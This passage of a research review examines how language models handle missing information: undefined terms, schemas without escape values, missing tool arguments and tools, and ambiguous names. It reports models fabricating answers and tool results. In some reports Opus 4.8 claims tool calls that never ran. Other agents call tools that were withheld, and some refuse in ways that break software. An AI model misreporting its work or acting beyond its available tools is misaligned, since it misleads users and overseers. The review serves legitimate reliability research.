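Definitions helped less in the contracts. GPT-5.6-terra answered 1,500 contract questions, deliberately chosen to include many hard ones, and got 320 wrong. Supplying the contract's own definition corrected 163 of these errors but made 83 correct answers wrong, so accuracy rose only from 78.7% to 84.0%.

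One reason may be that contract definitions often refer to text elsewhere. A definition that refers to Exhibit A doesn't help much without the exhibit, and in one case the published contract had the exhibit blacked out. The result also depends on the questions. On a separate set of 671 contract questions, which Wu and Xiao built around the definitions, the original wording raised accuracy from 77.2% to 98.2%. So the finding that definitions fix only half the errors shouldn't be taken as a general rate for contracts.

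### Doubtful answer keys

Models wrote most of the questions and their answer keys, and Wu and Xiao checked some of them. They gave two other models 20 questions from each source, along with the relevant text. Both models agreed with the key on 18 of the invented-vocabulary questions, 13 of the contract questions, 5 of the exchange questions and 3 of the Reddit questions.

One of the researchers then answered 27 of these 80 questions without seeing the keys and checked the disagreements against the source. The researcher confirmed 10 keys, judged 14 questions invalid or impossible to settle from the source, and left 3 as borderline. Only two of the nine keys for contract questions were confirmed. One question treated a removal as compulsory when the contract merely allowed it. Another offered only the letters A to D as answer options. The researcher had mostly picked questions on which the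 two models disagreed, so the share of bad keys in the full set should be much lower.

If a question's answer key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer ten times appears to have a stable error. This probably accounts for few of the 93 cases. If many keys were wrong, the model's answers should have kept differing from them once it had the source definition, but they then differed from only 26 of the 761. The contract results are less certain, and some of the 157 remaining errors may be due to faulty questions. A model that sorted those errors by cause attributed 39 to the question, but nobody has verified its labels.

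The study also doesn't show how common the problem is. On ContractNLI, a public test of whether a contract supports a given statement, adding all the matching definitions raised accuracy by only 1.1 points. Many everyday questions about contracts may not depend on exactly what a defined term covers.

### Gaps that leave a trace

Models do much better when it is obvious that information is missing. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) took questions that leading models could answer from a supplied text and damaged the text or the question in 176 ways. One method starts a passage with a pronoun that refers to nobody. For example, the passage says that "he" has started a new job at a technology firm, and the question is what his job is. Another method removes the fact that answers the question, so the text might say that a company called Apex bought a rival in 2022 without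 naming the rival.

The prompt instructed the models to answer only from the text and listed codes for declining, including one for missing information. When the text was a single passage that lacked the needed information, the models declined for the right reason 76% to 98% of the time.

That range somewhat overstates how well the models detected missing information. They also used the missing-information code as a catch-all for other defects, so some of the correct replies may have been default choices. GPT-4o had the highest score, 98.2%, but it also declined 62.8% of the questions it should have answered.

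Over all six kinds of defect, including ambiguity and contradiction, the best model gave the right reason for declining 73.0% of the time with a single passage. In a second test with ten passages per question, the best result was 47.4%. The second test is closer to normal use, because retrieval systems usually supply several passages. Both scores understate how often models declined, since a model that declined for the wrong reason was marked as failing. But some models did answer when they shouldn't have, including Amazon's Nova Premier, which answered 53.7% of the unanswerable questions in the ten-passage test. More text on the same subject gives a model more material for a plausible answer.

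The models' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy here too. When they chose the highest confidence level, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 68.5% of the time and GPT-4.1 only 40.6%. Muhamed and colleagues ran these tests in mid-2025, and newer models may well do better.

### Why an instruction may not be enough

A single sentence in the prompt can make a large difference when the material covers only part of a question. For *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) wrote five three-part questions on subjects such as British immigration rules and university admissions. He paired each question with six sets of reference material that covered one, two or all three parts. The incomplete sets were meant to tempt the model into a guess. One set includes the facts that visa applicants pay a health surcharge and that their families have the same entitlement to care, but omits what the surcharge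 buys, which makes it easy to conclude that care is free for everyone.

With no instruction about how to use the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the parts that the material didn't cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. Mohammadi then added two instructions, "Answer only from the reference material above" and one telling the model to say when the material didn't cover a part. The rates fell to 0% for Haiku and 6% for Llama, but Llama then withheld answers on 7% of the parts that the material did cover.

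Claude Haiku 4.5 also graded the answers, so it could have favoured its own. A second grader, Claude Sonnet 5.5, was stricter but found almost the same improvement for Haiku, from 85% to 2%. Sonnet also found more answers that overstated the material. It marked an unsupported addition in 17% of Haiku's answers to covered parts, even when Haiku had the instruction. For example, a model might turn "most programmes require 6.5" into "the required score is 6.5". The pilot has only 30 cases, all written by one person, so the exact rates are uncertain, but such a large fall is unlikely to be due to chance.

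The instruction works because the model can compare each part of the question with the material. If a student asks about tuition fees and the material never mentions them, the model finds no match. In the contract example, the comparison seems to succeed because the question is about reporting misuse of the trademarks and the clause covers exactly that. A model can follow the instruction and still get the answer wrong, because all it has added is a word's ordinary meaning. It can't stop relying on ordinary meanings altogether, since reading any text requires knowing what the words mean.

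This is an inference, because Wu and Xiao didn't test whether models would abstain or ask for a definition if given the option. But two other results support it. Mohammadi cites a study by Setiawan in which an instruction to abstain helped small models when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. A clause that uses a familiar word in an unfamiliar sense is closer to misleading evidence. Wu and Xiao also tried a decoding method designed to make a model rely more on the supplied text. On 1,200 contract questions with retrieved passages, it lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 71.9%.

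It is safer for the retrieval software to supply definitions than to rely on the model to notice that it needs them. In a further test on 1,200 contract questions, accuracy rose from 82.1% to 88.2% when the researchers detected the defined terms and added their definitions to the retrieved passages. Contracts suit this approach because they usually capitalise defined terms. A gaming community's glossary is harder to use, since a program that looks for "tank" will also find posts about fish tanks. The glossary entry should therefore state where its meaning applies. When Wu and Xiao added such wording, it prevented some of the errors in which a model applied a special meaning to an ordinary use of the word.

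## Required fields, tool arguments and tools that are not there

A model that detects missing information can report the gap in a chat. But many companies use models to fill in forms for other software, and a form may have no field for this.

Suppose a telephone company has a program that transcribes its support calls and a model that labels how each customer felt. One night the transcription program fails. For each call, the model receives the customer's number, the length of the call and the words "call audio not transcribed". It has to answer in this schema:

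```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "customer_sentiment": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["satisfied", "neutral", "frustrated"]
    }
  },
  "required": ["customer_sentiment"]
}
```

The line beginning with "enum" lists the only permitted values, and the last line makes the field compulsory. Any answer that fits the schema says how the customer felt. "Neutral" may look like a safe choice, but it is also a claim about someone the model knows nothing about. Here is the same schema with an escape value:

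```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "customer_sentiment": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["satisfied", "neutral", "frustrated", "insufficient_evidence"]
    }
  },
  "required": ["customer_sentiment"]
}
```

The field is still required, but the model can now fill it in truthfully. The company could make the field optional instead, but then a blank might mean either that there was no evidence or that the model omitted the field by mistake.

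The software that reads the answers also has to handle the new value correctly. Suppose the company had 1,000 calls, 50 of them without a transcript, and 190 of the other 950 had frustrated customers, which is 20%. If the model labels all 50 calls without a transcript "frustrated", the company's report will show 24%. With the escape value, the company can leave those calls out and get 20%. If its software counts "insufficient_evidence" as neutral, the report will show 19%.

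### Thirteen models and posts without replies

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) measured how much the output format affects fabrication, using inputs built so that the questions had no answer. It is a July 2026 preprint by a single independent researcher.

The main test used 40 invented social media posts on subjects such as health, parenting and personal finance. The model received each post with its like and reply counts, for example 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of the replies. It then had to describe the reaction in one of three formats. One was two to four sentences of prose, and the other two were schemas. The first schema gave every field a way to decline to answer, either "insufficient_evidence" or null. The second required a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative reaction, with no way to decline.

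Any specific claim about the replies was a fabrication, so a simple program could score the two schemas. A language model scored the prose, and two other models each agreed with its verdicts 93% of the time. The table shows how often each of the 13 models fabricated, mostly over 40 trials per format.

| Model | Prose | Schema with escape | Schema without escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
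| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Five other open-weight models | 95–100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in one of 40 trials when it wrote prose. When it filled in a schema, it never invented one if the schema had an option for missing information, and did so every time if the schema had no such option. In one answer, it reported that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had not been given.

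Usman concludes that the form itself causes hallucination. That fits GPT-5.5 well, but not most of the other models. The schema made an enormous difference to GPT-5.5, a moderate one to Gemma 4 e4B and little to most of the rest. The nine open-weight models already fabricated 91% of the time on average in prose, so the schema could raise that average by only nine points. Sonnet fabricated slightly less often with a schema than without one.

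The high rates in prose probably also explain why the escape value helped the open-weight models so little. Even with it, eight of the nine fabricated in at least 92% of trials. Gemma 4 26B fabricated in 60%, down from 88% in prose, so Usman's claim that all nine ignored the escape value is too strong. A model that describes nonexistent replies in prose evidently hasn't detected that they are missing, so it has no basis for choosing "insufficient_evidence" in a form. The two models that rarely fabricated in prose, GPT-5.5 and Opus, chose the escape value in at least 91% of trials.

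A developer can therefore ask the question in prose first. If the model replies that the transcript is missing, an escape value will probably work. If it invents an answer in prose too, the developer needs a better model or a program that checks for the transcript before calling the model.

### Constrained decoding

A model that is asked to fill in a form can still reply with a sentence. Some systems prevent this with constrained decoding. Before the model produces each token, software works out which tokens could continue a valid form and blocks the rest.

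Suppose the model is labeling a missing call and gives a refusal a probability of 0.90, "frustrated" 0.06, "neutral" 0.03 and "satisfied" 0.01. The schema doesn't permit a refusal, so the software removes it and rescales the rest to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The most likely output is now "frustrated", with no sign that a refusal had a probability of 0.90.

Usman tested five of the open-weight models with constrained decoding. They fabricated in 98% to 100% of trials without an escape value and in every trial with one. In about 200 trials, no model used the escape value for the sentiment, the themes or the representative reaction. Two models used it, 12 times in total, for a fourth field, on how controversial the post was.

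Usman takes this to mean that the models use the escape value only where they can do so without giving up an answer. A simpler explanation is that a word like "positive" was probably a much more likely continuation than "insufficient_evidence", since these five models fabricated in 82% to 100% of trials in prose. The result does show that making an escape value available isn't enough.

### An instruction the schema overrode

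Usman added a prompt instruction telling the models not to infer sentiment and to say so when there was no reaction data. In an earlier version of the task, this cut fabrication in prose from 39% to 4%. With the required fields, it made no difference to four of the six models tested, including GPT-5.5, which still fabricated every time.

Usman ran only ten trials per model, but if a model fabricates in all ten, the instruction probably works no more than about a quarter of the time. Phi-4 did respond to the instruction. It returned null in every field, which cut its fabrication rate from 100% to 0%. The schema didn't permit null, so strict software would have rejected the answer. Opus mostly refused with or without the instruction.

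The instruction asked for a statement that the schema had no field for, so the models couldn't follow both the instruction and the schema. Mohammadi's two sentences about staying within the reference material worked much better, but with answers in prose. A team that tested a prompt with prose answers needs to test it again after switching to structured output, especially if different people maintain the prompt and the schema.

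### Why fixed choices are worse than free text

Usman repeated the test with 20 support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 fabricated in 0% of trials in prose, 0% with the escape and 100% without it. The breakdown by field shows where the fabrications were:

| Required field | Type | GPT-5.5 fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Customer sentiment | One choice from a fixed list | 20 of 20 |
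| Main complaints | List of short texts | 3 of 20 |
| Representative quote | Free text | 0 of 20 |

In the free-text field, GPT-5.5 wrote that no quote was available. A model can't add such a remark when it must choose from a fixed list, so every required field with fixed choices should include an escape value. A program can enforce this rule because the schema specifies which fields are required and which values they accept.

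A smaller problem with free text is that software displaying customers' quotes might print "no quote available" in quotation marks, as if the customer had said it. Null is safer because software can recognise it reliably.

The scoring is strict about guesses. In one case, GPT-5.5 labelled a customer "frustrated" after seeing that the ticket had high priority and the customer had already contacted the company three times. A supervisor might well guess the same, but the label looks exactly like one based on a transcript, so the guess becomes an unflagged assumption. A second field stating whether the label came from the transcript or only from the ticket's details would let the company keep such guesses and tell them apart from labels based on transcripts.

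The three Claude models never invented anything about the tickets, in any format, although Sonnet had fabricated in at least 90% of trials with the posts. Usman suggests that models may be trained to treat inventing one person's words as more harmful than inventing a description of a crowd. But the ticket form also had a field for a verbatim quote, which makes the missing call much more obvious, and the test can't separate the two explanations. The Claude models and GPT-5.5 filled in every field correctly when the transcript was there, so caution alone doesn't explain the Claude results. A company that has tested a model on support tickets still has to test it on product reviews.

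### Refusals that break the software

Haiku's 0% in the last column of the main table is less useful than it looks. Haiku refused in all 40 trials and explained in prose why it couldn't fill in the form honestly. A program that expects a form can't read that explanation, so it will report an error that looks to the company like an outage.

Many programs respond to an error by trying again. Opus refused in 39 of 53 trials, fabricated in about seven and gave some other answer in about seven. If each retry had the same odds and the program kept trying until it received a form, it would store a fabrication about half the time, although Opus fabricates in only 13% of single attempts.

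With the tickets, Opus more usefully returned a small form of its own design, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. This still didn't match the schema, but software can at least read it and pass the reason on. Usman proposes that developers train models to return such forms. A company can get much the same result today by including one in its schema as a permitted answer.

GPT-5.5 with the escape value was the only combination in the main test that avoided both fabrications and broken forms.

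The exact rates may not carry over to other systems. Usman reached the GPT and Claude models through the companies' coding tools, which may add hidden instructions. Usman argues that these could only have made the effect look smaller, but a coding tool might also tell a model to follow formats strictly, which could make the effect look larger. The tests were only in English and covered only two kinds of form.

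### Missing arguments

Tool calls have required fields too. A weather tool needs a location, and a user who types "What's the weather?" hasn't given one. An escape value such as "insufficient_evidence" doesn't help much here, because a weather service can't look it up. The model has to find the location, ask for it or make one up.

In *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models*, Treviño, Contant and colleagues (2025) tested models on 599 queries from which they had removed a detail that a tool needed. In one example, the user asks for a translation of their name without giving the name, and the model sends the words "my name" to the translation tool.

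The researchers first asked each model whether it had enough information. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised that information was missing in 42% of queries, GPT-4o in 18% and the smallest Llama model in 2%. They then gave the models a tool for asking a person questions. Claude used it in 61% of the queries, GPT-4o in 58% and Qwen 72B in 29%.

GPT-4o therefore asked for help almost three times as often as it reported a gap. Asking a model whether it has enough information seems a poor way to predict what it will do, as Song and colleagues also found with their questionnaire.

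When the models could ask for the missing details, Claude's success rate rose from 31% to 61% and GPT-4o's from 36% to 61%. With complete queries they had reached 67% and 68%, so asking recovered about four fifths of the loss for both models.

Some guesses also worked. For a third of the queries, GPT-4o rated the information it had as sufficient and then gave an answer that passed. Asked "How is the stock performance today?", a model might look up the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and many users would be happy with that. But GPT-4o also graded the answers on whether they solved the query as the user had typed it. If the original query had named a company, an answer about the index might still have passed. The one-third figure measures how often the guesses were plausible, and the share that matched the missing detail could be much lower.

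*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) more directly tested whether models choose to ask or act. For each question, a model could call a tool, answer from memory, ask for more information or say that it couldn't help. In 1,062 of the 3,652 questions, the user had left out a required argument, so the right choice was to ask.

The Qwen 2.5 and xLAM models asked in more than half of these cases, but they still often called the tool with an invented argument. The Llama models called a tool almost regardless of the question. Three GPT-4 models took a 300-question version of the whole test, and the best chose the right kind of response 64% of the time.

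### Newer models and hidden mistakes

Those models date from 2024. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones in September 2026 on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public set of simulated conversations in which a model carries out tasks with tools. In 200 conversations, the user leaves out a required argument for one turn, and in another 200, the benchmark removes a needed tool for one turn. The table shows how often a model asked a question when an argument was missing, and how often it said it couldn't do something when a tool was missing.

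| Model | Asked when an argument was missing | Declined when a tool was missing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.5% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.0% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.0% | 66.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.0% | 26.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 85.5% | 37.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.0% | 49.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 24.0% | 22.0% |
| xLAM-2-70b | 8.5% | 17.0% |

These figures are generous because a program looked for the typical wording of a question or refusal and counted it anywhere in the conversation. When Zhao and colleagues counted only questions and refusals in the turn where the argument was missing, the rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 84% to 66%.

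Most of the general-purpose models now ask for a missing argument in the large majority of conversations. Surprisingly, GPT-5.4 asked less than half as often as GPT-5. This fits OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.4 sought less context than GPT-5.2 in health conversations. On another benchmark, where simulated airline and shop customers hold back details until asked, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 both asked in all 36 tasks. That test is easier to pass because customer service involves many questions anyway, and any of them could have counted.

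A model that doesn't ask for a missing value may have looked it up, skipped the step or made one up. Zhao and colleagues show cases where a model filled in placeholders such as "my_token", "1234567890" and "card123".

The leaderboard's scores don't reflect such mistakes, because the benchmark supplies the missing detail on the next turn whether or not the model asked for it, and the grader skips the turn where the model should have asked. xLAM-2-70b passed 74.5% of the conversations with a missing argument, although it asked a question in only 8.5% of them. GPT-5 passed 41.0% and GPT-5.4 passed 41.5%, even though one of them nearly always asks and the other usually doesn't.

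Outside a benchmark, the user may not volunteer the missing detail, and the first tool call may already have taken effect. A payment service will probably reject "card123", but an invented amount of £50 or an argument that names a real but wrong customer can pass its checks.

A strict format can't ensure that £50 is the amount the user wanted, but it can block a field that the tool doesn't have, such as "reason". In *better models worse tools*, the programmer Armin Ronacher describes newer Claude models adding made-up fields to tool calls. When he continued one user's session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time, and a strict mode for tool calls eliminated the failures in his runs. He suspects that Anthropic trained these models on tools like those in Claude Code, its coding agent, which would make them less reliable with other developers' tools.

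### Missing tools

Sometimes the model has all the arguments but no tool to use them with. In one conversation Zhao and colleagues describe, the user wanted to buy Tesla shares, but the benchmark had removed the tool for placing orders. The model, xLAM-2-8b, looked up the account and the share price, then called place_order for 150 shares anyway, with every argument correct. When the benchmark restored the tool on the next turn, the model placed the order again.

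This produced a duplicate order, so the simulator must have carried out the first call even though the tool wasn't on the model's list. Software can easily prevent this by refusing to run any tool that isn't on the current list.

Zhao and colleagues report that xLAM-2-8b called the withheld function in 72 of 78 audited failures (92.3%). This figure is uncertain for several reasons. Both raters were copies of Claude Opus 4.7. The paper's appendix lists only 48 xLAM conversations with a missing tool, so the 78 probably include other models. In seven of the 78, the model seems to have declined at the right point. The audit also describes the withheld tool as having "fired late", which might cover some calls made after the benchmark had restored the tool, when calling it was correct.

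The broader finding is more secure. Across all 200 conversations with a missing tool, xLAM-2-8b said that it couldn't do something in only 10%.

Most models in the study were better at asking for a missing argument than at recognising a missing tool. For example, when a user asked Qwen3-8B to fill a car's tank without saying how much fuel to add, it asked for the number of litres. When a user asked it to fill the tank and start the engine but the fuelling tool was missing, it started the engine and never mentioned the fuel.

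Zhao and colleagues think the reason is training. Models see plenty of examples of asking a question, which is a normal part of conversation, but their training mostly rewards calling a tool rather than declining to use one.

A missing argument is also easier to notice than a missing tool. The tool's description lists "litres" as a required argument, so the model can check whether the request supplies it. When the tool itself is missing, nothing marks the gap, and the model has to go through the whole list and conclude that no tool on it will do the job. Models did badly at a similar task in AbsenceBench, where they had to find deleted lines.

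Neither reason makes it inevitable. GPT-5.4 and xLAM-2-70b both declined more often than they asked. In an older test by Treviño and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 70% of missing tools but 42% of missing details, while GPT-4o recognised 6% of missing tools. The researchers put the question to each model directly, so the models didn't have to notice the problem themselves.

A model may call a tool even when it has none. Ross and colleagues included 258 questions with an empty tool list, and Llama 3.1 8B still chose to call a tool in 67% of them. The largest xLAM model did so in 9%. GPT-4o's rate was 26%, based on only 18 questions. A model that does this presumably makes up a tool like those it saw in training.

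Training can greatly reduce this, but it can also make a model too cautious. Ross and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter model that invented tools in 19% of these cases. Training it on examples of good responses lowered the rate to 7%, but its accuracy on ordinary tool calls fell from 62.2% to 57.5%. Training it instead on pairs of responses, one right and one wrong, lowered the rate to 1.2% and left its accuracy on ordinary calls almost unchanged at 62.5%. The smaller of their two models lost some accuracy with both methods.

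Zhao and colleagues tried to correct models while they were running, using software that looked for calls to tools that weren't on the list and for arguments nobody had supplied. One version withdrew the first such call and prompted the model to reply without a tool. The models declined more often, but they completed fewer conversations in 11 of 12 comparisons, largely because the software often stepped in at turns where the model should have used a tool. Another version replaced the call with a fixed sentence saying the step couldn't go ahead yet. This raised the completion rate in 11 of 12 comparisons, by up to 13 percentage points. But the software relied on the benchmark to identify exactly which turn had the missing tool or argument, and no real system has that information.

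### Invented results

A model can also invent what a tool returned. Earlier Claude models often did this in Anthropic's test with unavailable tools. In May and June 2026, Claude Code users reported that Opus 4.8 invented results for tools that were available but hadn't finished running.

*Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (yurukusa, 2026) collects several user reports from Claude Code's public issue tracker. Nobody has independently confirmed these reports. yurukusa runs Claude Code full-time and sells a handbook on failures like this, and so has some interest in making the problem look serious.

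Claude Code can run several tool calls at the same time. According to the reports, if one fails, the others may be cancelled and return either nothing or a cancellation notice. In issue 63538, a user reports that Opus 4.8 then made up both the missing output and an instruction from the user. Issue 63884 describes the model reporting results before the tasks had finished.

*Two unrelated Claude Code Opus 4.8 failures hit the same week*, a second article by Yurukusa (2026), describes a user who asked for the price of a flight. The model answered $891 per person before the search had returned anything. The real price was about $645, so the invented price was 38% too high, although the article calls it roughly double. In another report, a user checked the session's log and found no record of a tool call the model claimed to have made.

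As with the missing contract, the model can fill in the missing output from its prior, and "All tests passed" is a likely continuation of a test command whether or not the tests ran. A message saying that the command never ran should help, as with a failed upload, but it may not be enough, since some of these users' sessions apparently did contain a cancellation notice.

Several users said the problem went away when they switched back to Opus 4.7. Yurukusa admits to having no controlled test of this. The reports also don't show how common the failure is, because people who received correct results had no reason to file one.

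An invented tool result is easier to catch than an invented sentiment because the software keeps its own record of every tool call. It can check the model's claims against that record and flag a claim that tests passed if the record shows no completed test run.

That works only if the record survives. When a session becomes too long, Claude Code replaces the earlier part with a summary, which later sessions treat as fact. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) documents cases where a command ran out of time and the summary recorded its partial output as a confirmed result. The command's exit code, a number that programs return when they stop, was 143, which means something had terminated it. If the summary omits that number, a later session can't detect that the command never finished.

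## Names that match several records or none

Suppose a user who wants to reach Alex Moreno types "email Alex about the launch". The assistant calls its email tool with a subject, a message and Alex Novak's address. The call has every argument it needs and the address is genuine, but it belongs to the wrong person.

The assistant chose the right tool but applied it to the wrong target. In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, Babu and Indukuri (2026) call this an "entity binding failure", meaning a correct type of action applied to the wrong person, document, meeting or account.

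Software can collect every record that a name could plausibly mean, which is called the candidate set. If the set has one member, the reference is resolved. If it has more than one, the reference is ambiguous, and if it has none, the referent is absent. Other words in the request can shrink the set. If three people are named Alex but only Alex Moreno is working on the launch, one candidate remains. "The launch" also has a candidate set, because the company may be launching two products.

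A single match is good evidence only if the search covered the places where the right record could be. Suppose the user means a new supplier called Alex, whose address appears only in last week's email. A search of her contacts might return only one Alex, who would be the wrong person.

### The action gate

Babu and Indukuri put a check between choosing a tool and running it, which they call an action gate. For the email to Alex, it works as follows:

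1. The gate looks up which kinds of record the tool needs. An email needs a person as its recipient, and it may also need a document to attach.
2. It finds the words in the request that refer to those records, such as "Alex".
3. It retrieves the candidates for each reference and keeps every plausible one.
4. It scores each candidate from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the request.
5. It records the evidence for the best candidate, such as a job title or a recent message, so that someone can check the choice later.
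6. It lets the call run only if the best candidate for every required record scores above a minimum and is clearly ahead of the second. Otherwise the agent asks a question that tells the candidates apart, such as "Alex Moreno from the launch team or Alex Chen from customer service?"

The next table uses invented scores, a minimum of 0.8 and a required lead of 0.2.

| Candidates and scores | Result | Reason |
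|---|---|---|
| Moreno 0.93, Chen 0.40, Novak 0.35 | Send | Moreno fits well and is far ahead |
| Moreno 0.93, Chen 0.88, Novak 0.35 | Ask | Moreno's lead is only 0.05 |
| Moreno 0.55, nobody else | Ask | The only candidate fits poorly |
| Nobody | Ask | There is nothing to score |

The scores measure how well each candidate fits, so two people called Alex who both work on the launch can both score above 0.8. The required lead catches this case. It would be redundant if the scores were probabilities that added up to one, because a candidate above 0.8 would leave less than 0.2 for everyone else. The minimum score helps with the supplier, since a lone candidate always has a clear lead, even if it fits poorly.

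### What the gate prevented and what it left undone

Babu and Indukuri tested the gate on 60 office tasks involving email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue tickets. Five models from Amazon, Anthropic and Meta did every task with six methods, so each method had 300 runs. Four methods required the model to act. It either acted directly, chose from a filtered list of tools, or saw a list of candidate records first. The other two used a version of the gate and let the model ask or defer.

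| Method | Right target | Wrong target | Did not act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act directly | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Filter tools by similarity to the request | 75.0% | 24.0% | 1.0% |
| Filter tools by what the next step needs | 74.3% | 25.7% | 0% |
| Show the candidate records | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Gate | 31.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Gate that also filters tools and demands evidence | 26.0% | 0% | 74.0% |

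No method chose the wrong tool, so all six would have scored perfectly on an evaluation of tool choice alone. Showing the model the candidates did not change the rate of wrong targets. The candidates included several people called Alex, but the model had no rule for when to stop.

The simpler gate avoided wrong targets by making the models act much less often. When the models acted directly, they hit the right target in 222 runs and the wrong one in 78. With the gate, they hit the right target in 95 runs and deferred in the other 205, so at least 127 of the deferrals were on tasks where the same model had found the right target by acting directly.

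Babu and Indukuri report that the gate never asked an unnecessary question, but they count a question as unnecessary only if the task had a single plausible candidate from the start. A user might well also consider a question unnecessary if the assistant would have picked the document they meant without asking.

By the earlier arithmetic, asking 205 one-minute questions to prevent 78 mistakes saves time if each mistake would waste more than about 2.6 minutes. That ratio applies only to this test, which Babu and Indukuri deliberately filled with ambiguous references. They caution that the rates are diagnostic and don't estimate how often deployed agents choose the wrong target. In an office where most requests are clear, a gate would prevent far fewer mistakes, and it might still ask many questions if its thresholds were strict.

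The errors also came from a few kinds of task. The published percentages imply that all five models failed the same eight calendar tasks, producing 40 of the 78 errors. They typically rescheduled another event related to the launch, such as an internal meeting about it. The wording of the request may be partly to blame, since all five models missed the intended event every time.

Another 25 errors came from five tasks with no right answer, such as deleting "the old launch plan" when there were several old launch plans. Any action on these tasks counted as an error, and models using the first four methods had to act. The remaining 13 errors involved people with the same name and projects that appeared in several systems. Surprisingly, the models made no mistakes with document versions, similar customer accounts or near-duplicate records.

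The comparison therefore measures the effect of permission to ask as much as the effect of the gate. Babu and Indukuri acknowledge that different prompts might have made the first four methods safer. They also built the gate largely from structured prompts that told the model to compare candidates, so the scores were the model's own uncalibrated judgements. The test shows that models can hold back when given such instructions, but it leaves open which thresholds would suit a real address book.

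### The right identifier in view

Asking the user to clarify doesn't help if the agent has already found the right record and then submits a different one. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, had to submit a filtered bibliography for a research review. It looked up the task details, which gave the citation set's identifier as cites_filtered_v3, and completed all the required checks. Then it submitted cset_filtered_61, and the simulator blocked the action.

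The review's own identifier was rev_cutoff_61, so the model may have blended the two. It may also have taken the wrong identifier from one of the three lookups that Lin and colleagues leave out of their published excerpt.

In a second case, the same model changed a logging setting on a service called admin-api and then had to create a task to validate the change. It correctly copied the revision number that the first step had returned, but it put the change request number, CHG-DIAG-013, in the field for the service name.

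Lin and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, and their overall results suggest that such slips are uncommon. They tested five models, each with two harnesses (the software that runs a model's tools), on 656 cases. In tasks that called for one action, agents that finished the required lookups before acting succeeded 93% to 100% of the time in nine of the ten model-harness combinations, and 83% of the time in the tenth. Acting too early was much more common. When agents tried to act in these tasks, they did so before finishing the lookups 37% to 67% of the time.

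An agent can also look up the wrong record and still do the right thing. Suppose a customer has two charges of $49.99, C1 and C2, and asks for a refund of C2. An agent that reads only C1 and then refunds $49.99 on C2 gets the amount right by luck. Lin and colleagues count this as a failure, because facts about one charge don't establish anything about another. A test that checked only the final account balance would miss this failure.

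These mistakes need a different fix than the case of the three Alexes. Asking "Which citation set do you mean?" would waste the user's time, since the answer is already in the agent's context. The surest fix is to have software copy the identifier into the call from the record the agent selected, so the model never retypes it.

If the model has to write the identifier itself, software can compare it with the one in the selected record. A looser check would accept any identifier that had appeared earlier in the session. This would catch an invented identifier but could accept CHG-DIAG-013 in the field for a service, so the software also has to check that the identifier is the right type for the field.

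Having a model review a proposed call may also help. Lin and colleagues gave three of the combinations a complete set of evidence and a proposed action with an invalid argument. Each combination rejected all 24 such actions. When the same three had to gather the evidence and carry out the action themselves, they completed only 28% to 52% of 100 tasks. Reviewing a proposed call therefore seems much easier than producing one, at least when the evidence has already been gathered. With only 24 cases, a perfect score is still compatible with missing about one bad call in nine.

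Lin and colleagues also built software that organises the evidence and checks each proposed action before submission, including whether its arguments match the values given in the task. One version, which gathered much of the evidence automatically, raised success in all ten combinations, by between 0.3 and 16.2 percentage points. Another, which let the model choose the lookups, raised Qwen's success by 11.6 points but lowered Claude's by 9.1. With GPT, it raised success on single actions from 52.7% to 74.0% but lowered it on branching workflows from 64.4% to 32.6%. Both versions changed much more than the handling of identifiers, so we can't tell from the results how much the argument check contributed.

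### Lookups that return nothing

Sometimes an agent searches for a record that doesn't exist. Lin and colleagues took 43 single-action tasks and made one decisive record unavailable in each, without changing the request or the tools. Three combinations of model and harness still acted in 47% to 54% of runs, though they had acted far more often when the record was available.

In 65 of the 66 runs where the agents acted anyway, they called the tool that should have returned the missing record at some point in the run. This doesn't prove that they noticed the gap before acting, because they may have called the tool to look up something else, or only after they had acted.

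The researchers then had the requester claim that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory. This reassurance made the agents act less often, in 6, 10 and 6 of the 43 tasks, compared with 23, 20 and 23 before. A general warning that missing evidence doesn't imply safety had little effect, and agents still acted in 21, 20 and 21 tasks. Lin and colleagues conclude that agents respond more to a conflicting claim than to absence alone. The claim also drew attention to the missing record, which may have helped in the same way as the "missing line" markers in AbsenceBench.

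If software finds no record that matches a name, it should block any action that depends on the missing record and report why. This is much more reliable than passing the empty result to the model and hoping that it stops.

### Software libraries that do not exist

Programmers usually rely on other people's code, which they install as libraries, also called packages, from public registries such as npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python and crates.io for Rust. A programmer who half-remembers a name from an old tutorial may ask a model to use a package that nobody has published.

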